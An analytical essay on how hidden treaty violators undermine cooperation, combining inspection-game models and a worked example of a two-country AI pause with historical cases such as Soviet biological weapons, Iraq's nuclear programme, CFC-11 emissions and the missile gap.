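Knowing who the defectors are is not always enough to sustain public goods, because a known defector may still enjoy what the others provide. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that large groups with some permanent defectors can cooperate only if they can push a defector's payoff below the group's average. Members cannot do this by paying each other to contribute, because the payments only move money around within the group, and a defector who pays nothing keeps her money and still enjoys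 the public good. Compulsory fines on defectors solve the problem, as does an outside sponsor who can afford to pay every contributor and whom everyone trusts to do so.

Many cases lie between private deals and pure public goods. Suppose helping a partner costs 1, gives the partner 3, and also benefits every bystander. If each bystander gains less than 1, patient players who can see all actions can cooperate by refusing to help defectors. If each gains more than 1, cooperation fails in a large group, because a defector whom nobody helps still gains too much from the help others give each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the threshold is half the difference between the partner's benefit and the helper's cost.

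Fines and blacklists also work only against offenders who can be identified. A trader who can return under a new name escapes a bad record, which is one reason communities often make newcomers earn trust before treating them well. Villagers cannot fine a boat they have not identified, or refuse to trade with its owner. They can still threaten to reopen the fishing ground to everyone if the catch falls, but this deters a hidden poacher only if the villagers would notice the missing fish. Reopening the ground also punishes the honest boats.

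## What do hidden violators do to a treaty?

Unlike the villagers, the members of a treaty have a list of who has promised to stop, a right to inspect one another, and agreed penalties. Hidden violators can still cause three problems: a member may cheat in secret, an unknown outsider may carry on with the banned activity, and members may wrongly suspect a member who is keeping the agreement.

Treaty penalties directly affect only members who cheat. An unknown outsider hasn't signed the treaty, and the members don't know where to send inspectors or whom to penalise. Penalising an honest member does harm, because a country that expects punishment whether or not it cheats has less reason to comply.

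### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied secret cheating on treaties since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on the subject. In an inspection game, an inspector checks whether another party is keeping to the rules, and that party decides whether to break them. In a simple version by Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a state gets 0 if it complies. It gains $d$ from a violation that the inspector misses and loses $b$ from one that the inspector detects. If the inspector misses a violation with probability $\beta$, complying is better when

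$$d\beta < b(1-\beta), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad 1-\beta > \frac{d}{b+d}$$

If a violator gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, a detection chance of just over 20 percent is enough for deterrence, which means making a violation not worth attempting. An inspector can therefore deter violators without being likely to catch them.

Countries usually have no court that can punish a treaty violator, so the only penalty for being caught is whatever the other members do in response. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) analyses what can sustain an agreement without an outside enforcer when members can't perfectly verify compliance through inspection, monitoring or intelligence. One of Wittman's paradoxes is that the better a verification technology is, the less often countries use it.

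The payoffs above show how this can happen. If each visit has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, an inspector has to inspect 40 percent of the time to reach a 20 percent chance of detection. If each visit has an 80 percent chance, inspecting 25 percent of the time is enough. When inspections are costly, the better inspector therefore makes fewer of them, so a small number of inspections doesn't by itself mean that a treaty is weak.

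An inspection game starts from a list of parties to inspect. For example, *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) studies how to divide inspections among the states under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A party missing from the list gets no inspections, so unless intelligence services happen to find it, its chance of detection is zero and no penalty, however large, can deter it.

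### The honest member under suspicion

Inspections can also produce false alarms, which harm both sides. Avenhaus shows that if the inspector can choose whether to inspect, false alarms rule out an equilibrium in which the state always complies. If the state were certain to comply, inspections could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop inspecting, and the state would then cheat. In equilibrium, the state cheats some of the time. Suppose inspections catch half of all violations and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when the state complies. If the inspector gains five times as much from catching a violation as it loses from a false alarm, the state cheats about 4 percent of the time.

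An inspector can do better if it can make a binding announcement in advance that it will inspect every time, with a false-alarm rate chosen so that the state gains nothing by cheating. The state then complies. *Inspector Leadership* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) develops this idea partly because most inspected parties do comply, which models that assume a violation can't explain.

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objects that earlier models of this kind sometimes require the inspector to accuse a state it believes innocent, wrecking a treaty it would rather keep. The inspector would do so only if something forced it to keep its word.

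In O'Neill's model, an observer doesn't know how strongly the other side wants to cheat and sees only an imperfect signal of its guilt or innocence. The table compares two tests in one numerical example.

| | Weaker test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the state is cheating | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of an alarm if the state is complying | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
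| Chance that it has cheated, after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it has cheated, after no alarm | 50% | 3% |

The better test deters most cheating, so innocent states set off a larger share of the remaining alarms. After an alarm, the observer is less sure that the state cheated than it would be with the weaker test, but it is much better off overall.

O'Neill uses this result to argue against Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to give unambiguous evidence. O'Neill prefers the standard of the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations, which asked whether a system would allow a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, a better test slightly increases cheating, from 12.5 to 14.3 percent, because the observer uses it mainly to cut false accusations from 24 to 10 percent. Both sides still prefer the better test. Even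 a good system sometimes leaves honest members under suspicion, so a treaty needs a way to clear them.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

A government could clear itself of suspicion by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments often refuse because inspectors would learn too much. A visit that shows a military base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

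In their model, one state can arm and another can monitor it. Suppose that in any period an attempt to arm costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $q$. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, and if it doesn't, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability $\tau$. Let $G$ be what the new weapons would gain the arming state compared with its position once the agreement had broken down. Let $S$ be what the agreement saves the two sides together, all of which could go towards rewarding compliance. Leaving out the discount from one period to the next, the arming state can be relied on only if

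$$\left[q + \tau(1-q)\right] S \;\ge\; qG - k$$

The left side is the reward for complying multiplied by the chance that cheating forfeits it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. If $S$ is 2, $G$ is 10 and $k$ is 0.1, an attempt with a 10 percent chance of success requires a 39 percent chance of detection. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the required chance of detection is 94 percent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

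Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if enough monitoring to meet the first requirement would violate the second. If monitoring had no effect on security, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation, because with perfect monitoring a state that started to arm would gain no advantage over arming without an agreement.

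Iraq could not clear itself of suspicion after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that guarded him and hid the weapons programmes. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

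The trade-off was easier to manage where monitoring could be narrow. In the 1920s the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in plain sight, but not aircraft or armies, because limiting those would have required inspectors. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead used a sensor at a factory gate that could detect a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

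Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral inspector could report only whether a state was complying, if both sides trusted it and neither could infiltrate it. Better satellites and other sensors could make inspectors unnecessary. Open societies should also find it easier to reach agreements with one another, because they have fewer secrets for an inspector to expose. Technology with both civilian and military uses worsens the trade-off. Almost all technology has both, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*, and the harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more an inspector has to see.

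There are several reasons to treat the theory with some caution. Much of the evidence consists of officials saying they feared espionage, which is also a convenient excuse for opposing a treaty on other grounds. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting secrets. Other scholars have seen domestic politics as the main obstacle, though Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy mainly because governments refuse the inspections that would satisfy them. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, raises the earlier question of why adversaries choose to negotiate at all.

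The model also assumes that every alarm is true. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much, but a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain because compliance would no longer protect a state from punishment. They show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm. Neither version has a third state that the other two don't know about.

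### A worked example: two countries pause AI

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates what deterrence would require in an agreement between two countries to pause work on the most advanced AI. One country is six months ahead of the other. The danger is a breakout, a secret advance meant to win a decisive lead before the other side can respond.

Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country whose breakout goes unanswered gets 3.2, and a country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. If a country discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0, as in an open race. The threat to restart is believable because 1.0 is better than 0.6. With $P$ as the chance of timely detection, pausing is at least as good as a breakout if

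$$2.5 \ge 1.0\,P + 3.2\,(1-P), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P \ge \frac{0.7}{2.2} \approx 0.32$$

A 32 percent chance of timely detection is therefore enough to deter a breakout. A country that attempted one anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window, the time that others have to detect a breakout and answer it before it succeeds. Gan assumes that monitoring uncovers a breakout at an average rate of $m$ findings a month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of $w$ months is $1-e^{-mw}$, which reaches 32 percent when $mw$ is 0.383. Each country pays $27m$ for monitoring, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. So an agreement is possible if

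$$\frac{0.383}{w} \le \frac{1.5}{27}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w \ge 6.89 \text{ months}$$

In words, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either side gains from cooperating.

The response window shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries stop improving their AI, but they keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. A secret project that starts later has more computing power, so it catches up with the paused leader sooner.

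| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from cooperating | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The cost of monitoring overtakes the gain at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8. The model doesn't apply after that, because a breakout could not succeed before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries could not agree even at the start. With a two-month delay in restarting a paused programme, the agreement could last only until month 10.9.

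Rivals that are more alike have less time to reach an agreement. If the second country is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible unless monitoring becomes cheaper. The parties can improve their prospects by doing equal amounts of safety research during the pause and verifying it. This makes cooperation more valuable and moves the last date for an agreement to month 25.5.

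These dates illustrate how the inputs combine and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring rather than estimating them, and the results are sensitive to these choices. When Gan uses the much higher risks of disaster in the scenario behind the model, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout, which means its threat to restart is not credible. Under these risks, the agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less dangerous. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in Gan's simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after the pause ends. Even when cooperation is possible, both countries racing remains an equilibrium.

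The model has exactly two players, and each knows that the other exists. It doesn't include a third country or company working in secret. Even if each side's monitoring showed that the other was keeping the agreement, both could still lose to a developer that neither was watching.

### Deterrence without assurance

Deterrence differs from assurance, which is justified confidence that no violation is under way. In Gan's example, even if both countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start of the pause, a breakout would succeed 51 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would require each country to spend about 5.2, more than three times its gain.

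If deterrence works, nobody attempts a breakout, so its chance of success doesn't matter. But setting monitoring high enough to deter a breakout requires knowing what it is worth to the other side. If it were worth 4.2 instead of 3.2, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32 to 53 percent, and monitoring set at the lower level would be too weak. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) describes one response to this uncertainty, which is to aim for "excess deterrence", in effect a margin of safety.

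If a monitoring system is designed only to deter cheating, the absence of alarms is also weak evidence of compliance. Suppose a country thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has started a breakout despite the risk, and that a breakout would have a 32 percent chance of triggering an alarm within twelve months. If twelve months pass without an alarm, the country should still put the chance of a breakout at 7 percent. Governments that want to know that nobody is cheating may therefore remain worried even if the treaty removes any reason to cheat.

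### How suspicion spreads

With more than two members, one government's doubts can bring down the whole treaty. Suppose ten countries have agreed to stop fishing a depleted stock, and each will leave if it expects more than a certain number of fleets to be fishing. The most nervous country's limit is 0.5 fleets, the next one's is 1.5, and so on up to 9.5. Each country expects 0.4 hidden fleets from outside the treaty on average, which is below every limit, so nobody leaves.

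A satellite picture then raises the estimate to 0.6. The most nervous country leaves and starts fishing openly, so the others now expect 1.6 fleets. That exceeds the second country's limit of 1.5, so it leaves too, and the expected number rises to 2.6. Eventually all ten leave because the estimate changed by 0.2, and the picture may have been misleading. If the second country's limit had been 2, only the first country would have left. How many countries leave depends on the gaps between their limits, and governments may not know one another's limits.

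A government's departure can also be evidence of a hidden fleet, even if the government gives no reason for leaving. Suppose the members put the chance of a hidden fleet at 10 percent. A government that had found one would have an 80 percent chance of leaving, while a government facing no hidden fleet would have a 20 percent chance of leaving for domestic reasons. Once one government leaves, the others should raise their estimate from 10 to 31 percent.

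Members who expect this may stop cooperating before it happens. In the earlier fishing example, two countries with slightly different estimates could fail to cooperate however few hidden fleets they suspected, because each worried about the other's worries. False alarms add to the danger, and they become more likely as membership grows. If each of ten honest members has a 10 percent chance of setting off a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 65 percent.

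The closest laboratory parallel is van Huyck and colleagues' experiments, in which effort collapsed in large groups. This supports the general pattern but not these particular numbers, because players in the experiments could see information that treaty members often have to guess.

### Entry rules, exit rules and penalties

Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms give countries their own reasons to join and comply. One such term is a minimum-participation rule, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough countries have joined.

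This rule can solve the problem of the two countries that each worry the other won't stop fishing. Fishing is worth 0.6 to each of them, and a successful joint stop is worth 1. A country that stops alone gets nothing, but under the rule neither has to stop until both have signed, so a country that signs alone keeps fishing and still gets 0.6. Signing is then worthwhile as long as the average number of hidden fleets is no more than 0.51, the same limit as for a country that is sure its partner will stop. The rule does nothing about the hidden fleets, though. And because it depends on signatures rather than compliance, a country that intends to cheat can also sign.

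If the minimum still applies after the treaty takes effect, and all ten members are needed to meet it, any departure ends the treaty. This discourages countries from leaving for a small advantage, but it also means that one mistaken departure ends the treaty for everyone. A minimum of eight would allow two departures, though this helps only if the stock can survive two countries fishing openly.

A withdrawal clause lets members leave legally, which makes joining less risky. Suppose the fishing treaty runs for ten years, and a country that discovers a hidden fleet after two years can leave and fish for the remaining eight. Stopping in vain is then worth 0.48 instead of nothing, and stopping is worthwhile with an average of up to 1.47 hidden fleets instead of 0.51. The clause helps only if someone finds the fleet.

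Many treaties require members to give notice before withdrawing. A long notice period gives members time to check a suspicion and slows a cascade of departures, but it also slows the response to a real breakout. In Gan's example, the response window starts at 12 months and must still be at least 6.89 months after any delay is subtracted. If a country had to give more than about five months' notice before responding to a breakout, the agreement would be impossible from the first day.

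A treaty could require long notice for ordinary withdrawal and allow members to suspend their obligations at once after a confirmed violation. How well this works would depend largely on who confirms violations and how often they are wrong. Gan assumes that every finding of a violation is true, so the model can't show how to balance a fast response against the risk of acting on a false alarm.

Penalties on outsiders, such as trade restrictions, make staying out less attractive. If they reduce the value of continuing to fish from 0.6 to 0.4, a country that trusts its partners will stop fishing when there are, on average, up to 0.92 hidden fleets. But members can penalise only the outsiders they know about, and the penalties may encourage outsiders to hide. Suppose outsiders that fish openly and members caught cheating both face a penalty of 0.3. If members catch 30 percent of cheats, a country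 that intends to keep fishing loses 0.3 by staying out, but only 0.09 on average by joining and cheating. To remove the incentive to join and cheat, the penalty for cheating would have to be at least 1.0.

The members may still be able to hinder an undetected outsider by controlling something it needs, such as marine engines for a fishing fleet or advanced chips for an AI project. They don't have to identify the buyer if they know all the sellers. Such controls don't stop an outsider that has already stockpiled what it needs or can make it at home.

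## What happened when earlier agreements had hidden violators?

Governments have made both mistakes described in the theory. They have relied on partners who were secretly breaking an agreement, and they have prepared for hidden weapons that did not exist. Five episodes left enough evidence to compare. The Soviet Union's biological weapons, Iraq's nuclear programme and the production of a banned gas called CFC-11 were real violations. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a false alarm about Soviet missiles. In the nuclear test-ban talks that ended in 1963, the two sides could not agree on how to detect secret tests that might never take place.

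### Biological weapons under a treaty without inspections

In November 1969 the United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme, and by the end of 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had already given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

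At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. It grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven plants were on standby and could together make thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of an order.

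Outsiders got a hint of the programme in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the laboratory. Chas (2022) notes that the programme's full extent emerged only through defectors. The first was the director of a major Soviet laboratory, who fled to Britain in October 1989.

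American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. According to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, when a Biopreparat official delivered one written denial to the foreign ministry, the deputy minister replied that he knew none of it was true.

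Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories. Talks on how to do so ended in 1996 without success. Western aid programmes gained access to the civilian sites, but the three main military laboratories were still closed in 2014. The convention remains in force and still has no inspections.

The Soviet Union also had reason to suspect a hidden violator. After 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work. The National Security Council learned of this in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

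After interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg rejects the idea that the deception caused the Soviet expansion, which followed within months. The American messages also do not appear in Soviet documents that became available in 2006, but this is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971 because the documents date from 1986 onwards.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

As a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors checked the declarations on site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that this system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

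From the early 1980s, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. One method used huge electromagnets to separate the isotopes. According to a former inspector's assessment on exportcontrols.info, the programme was due to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

Inspectors uncovered this work only after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991 and the ceasefire terms gave them far wider access than before. During the second inspection, that June, Iraqi officials turned inspectors away from some sites and removed equipment that the chief inspector had ordered them to leave in place. The IAEA reported later that year that photographs of the equipment helped convince the team that Iraq had an undeclared enrichment programme. Inspectors eventually found the magnet poles, which are pictured in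 the IAEA Bulletin (1992).

Later inspections showed that Iraq had also produced and separated undeclared plutonium in facilities the IAEA was already inspecting. Australia's delegate called this a cause for special concern, according to IAEA records. Regular inspections can still miss work done between visits.

Iraq was slow to admit the rest. It denied any work on weapons until October 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and disclosed much more after General Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995. Because Iraq had lied for so long, it struggled to convince anyone when it did suspend its programmes.

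According to the Iraq Inquiry, Hans Blix, who led the IAEA at the time, later wrote that Iraq's secret enrichment "shook the world". In May 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, under which a state gives inspectors more information and wider access. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* traces the protocol to experiences in South Africa and North Korea as well as Iraq.

Baker explains that the protocol makes it politically much easier for inspectors to visit a suspicious site. They still depend partly on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline to sign it, though refusing may draw suspicion.

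### A violation that showed up in the air

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but decline.

Two networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. By 2013 its concentration was falling more slowly than before, although it should have been falling faster. Scientists reported in 2018 that somebody was probably making the gas again. The table gives emissions in thousands of tonnes a year, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021). The margins are one standard deviation.

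| Period | Global emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced the source by combining measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind models, which estimated where the polluted air had come from. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, out of a global increase of 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes (Science News, *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*).

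Most of the Chinese increase came from Shandong and Hebei provinces. There were too few stations to locate individual factories, according to Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019).

Higher CFC-11 emissions can come from old foam or scrapped refrigerators as well as from new production. But factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce another gas, CFC-12, at the same time. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, and they fell a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. This pattern fits secret production followed by a crackdown.

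China disputed the evidence but announced stricter enforcement and carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019. The inspectors found far less CFC-11 production than the air measurements implied. Even so, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues found in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021) that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 percent (plus or minus 30 points) of the decline from the peak years. Nobody has identified where the rest of the decline came from, because large parts of the world have no monitoring stations nearby.

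If the reductions last, the extra chlorine in the atmosphere will stay below 60 parts per trillion. If emissions had continued at their 2002–2016 average, it would have reached about 300 parts per trillion by 2100. The secret producers also left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in new foam and other products, and it will leak out for years.

The method could have missed a violation a few times smaller. The measured global increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, with a standard deviation of 7,000, so the total alone would not have been conclusive. The scientists also relied on other signs, such as a growing difference between the northern and southern hemispheres. In 2019, emissions may still have been anywhere from 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what they would have been without the secret production.

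### The missiles that were not there

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that it was mass-producing such missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, compares the number of launchers American intelligence forecast in February 1960 with the number the Soviet Union turned out to have.

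| Launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The analysts knew they had little evidence. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. In a new estimate that August, the agencies acknowledged that they could not positively identify any operational site, but they still offered three possible forecasts for mid-1963, of 200, 400 and 700 launchers. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the estimate as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*.

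U.S. intelligence agencies disagreed about what the lack of evidence for the missiles meant. Air Force intelligence thought the missiles existed and the United States had failed to find them. The head of Army intelligence objected that failed searches were evidence too, and that dismissing them led to "unrealistic over-estimation". CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles could need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

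New sources settled the argument. In August 1960 a satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had hardly any missiles. That summer, satellite pictures showed launch complexes under construction.

In September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the agencies' estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still estimated about 50. Even the lower figure was too high, but the agencies' new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 proved correct. Soviet leaders had built few of their first missiles because these were cumbersome and a better model was coming.

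A partial search can rule out a large hidden programme while leaving a small one quite possible. By September 1961 American intelligence had good satellite coverage of just over half of the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put missiles. The analysts assumed about eight launchers to a complex, so a force of 200 would have needed 25 complexes. If each complex had an independent, even chance of lying in a covered area, the chance of missing all 25 was about one in 34 million. A force with only one complex would have had a one in two chance of being missed.

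No treaty limited these missiles, so Khrushchev was breaking no promise. He gained from the uncertainty by appearing stronger than he was, but he also gave the United States a reason to build more. According to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines by 1967. He argued in the same speech that security required planning for "a worst plausible case".

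The missile gap cannot explain the whole build-up, because the United States deployed most of these weapons after learning that the gap did not exist. Counting existing launchers did not reveal Soviet plans. In November 1965 the agencies forecast 200 to 250 launchers of one new type by mid-1968. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* later raised this forecast to between 320 and 400.

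### How many inspections are enough?

The effort to count Soviet missiles damaged another set of talks. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. The dispute wrecked a summit in Paris at which the two countries might have agreed on a nuclear test ban, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

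The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. That summer, experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismographs could not always distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to check suspicious tremors.

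During the early 1960s, American officials usually asked for 20 inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three at most and for a time refused any. In December 1962, Khrushchev again offered two or three, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been in the room, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

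By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert, and that both were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The original figure of 20 did have a technical basis. It was meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year.

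Suppose there are 100 unidentified tremors a year, some of which are secret tests. Inspectors visit a random selection of the sites, and they always detect a test if they visit its site.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

In the earlier inspection example, a detection chance of just over 20 percent was enough for deterrence. By that standard, three inspections would deter a country that needed ten tests a year, but twenty would fall just short of deterring one that needed a single test. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. But the right number of inspections depended on how much a cheating country could learn from one or two explosions, which seismologists could not determine.

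The Americans also disagreed among themselves about the purpose of inspection. Secretary of State Christian Herter would accept an imperfect system that discouraged cheating. Conservative Republican senators demanded an ironclad one, which meant assurance as well as deterrence. McNamara later argued that the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, with some reason, since Eisenhower's government hoped that inspections would help to open up Soviet society. Inspections would also have exposed his bluff about Soviet missiles. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

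In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections, and the negotiators turned to a narrower treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and the fallout from them, but underground testing became routine. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

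### Traces, delays and what survived

| Episode | Physical trace | Time hidden or in doubt | What revealed the truth | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Little, apart from one anthrax outbreak | 14 years after the treaty took effect | A defector | Treaty survived, still without inspections |
| Iraq's nuclear work | Large equipment, but no routine inspection of the undeclared sites | About nine years | Defeat in war, then inspections | Treaty survived, with stronger inspections |
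| CFC-11 | Gas measurable around the world | About five years | Air measurements | Treaty survived, and emissions fell |
| Missile gap | Launch sites visible from above | About four years | Satellites and a spy | No treaty existed |
| Test-ban talks | Tremors that resembled earthquakes | No known violation | – | Partial treaty |

Physical traces helped reveal violations only where somebody was recording them. The scientists who detected the CFC-11 emissions could compare their readings with measurements going back to the 1970s. In Iraq, the magnets and the buildings that held them were large enough to see, but routine inspectors were visiting other sites.

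All three treaties that had a real violator survived its discovery, whereas the fishing countries in the earlier example left one after another. These treaties had an unusual advantage because the other members had little wish to resume what they had given up. The United States had abandoned biological weapons before the convention existed, most countries no longer needed CFC-11, and Iraq's neighbours did not respond to its exposure by building nuclear bombs.

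The test moratorium is a better guide to agreements in which each side holds back only because the other does. American officials had worried that the Soviet Union was testing in secret. The Soviet Union resumed testing openly on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

The record also leaves out violations that nobody has found. The Soviet biological programme became known because people defected and the Soviet state collapsed, and Iraq's because it lost a war. A similar programme in a stable country that had not lost a war might still be secret. The delays in the table are probably shorter than the average for all violations, because those hidden longest may not have been found yet.

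The same problem affects the most encouraging finding in Baker's study, that the strongest system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures and detected every known attempt at a serious violation. A missed violation enters the record only if something else exposes it later. Suppose a system had missed three violations, and each had an even chance of being exposed by now through a defector, a war or a change of government. There would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three remained unknown. The clean record is evidence that these systems work, but it rests on at most a few known attempts.

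### Lessons for agreements on AI

Baker uses the nuclear record to judge whether governments could verify limits on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that governments managed in nuclear arms control. The two most important preparations are a way to inspect chips without exposing secrets and an initial, incomplete system that governments can strengthen quickly when they want to.

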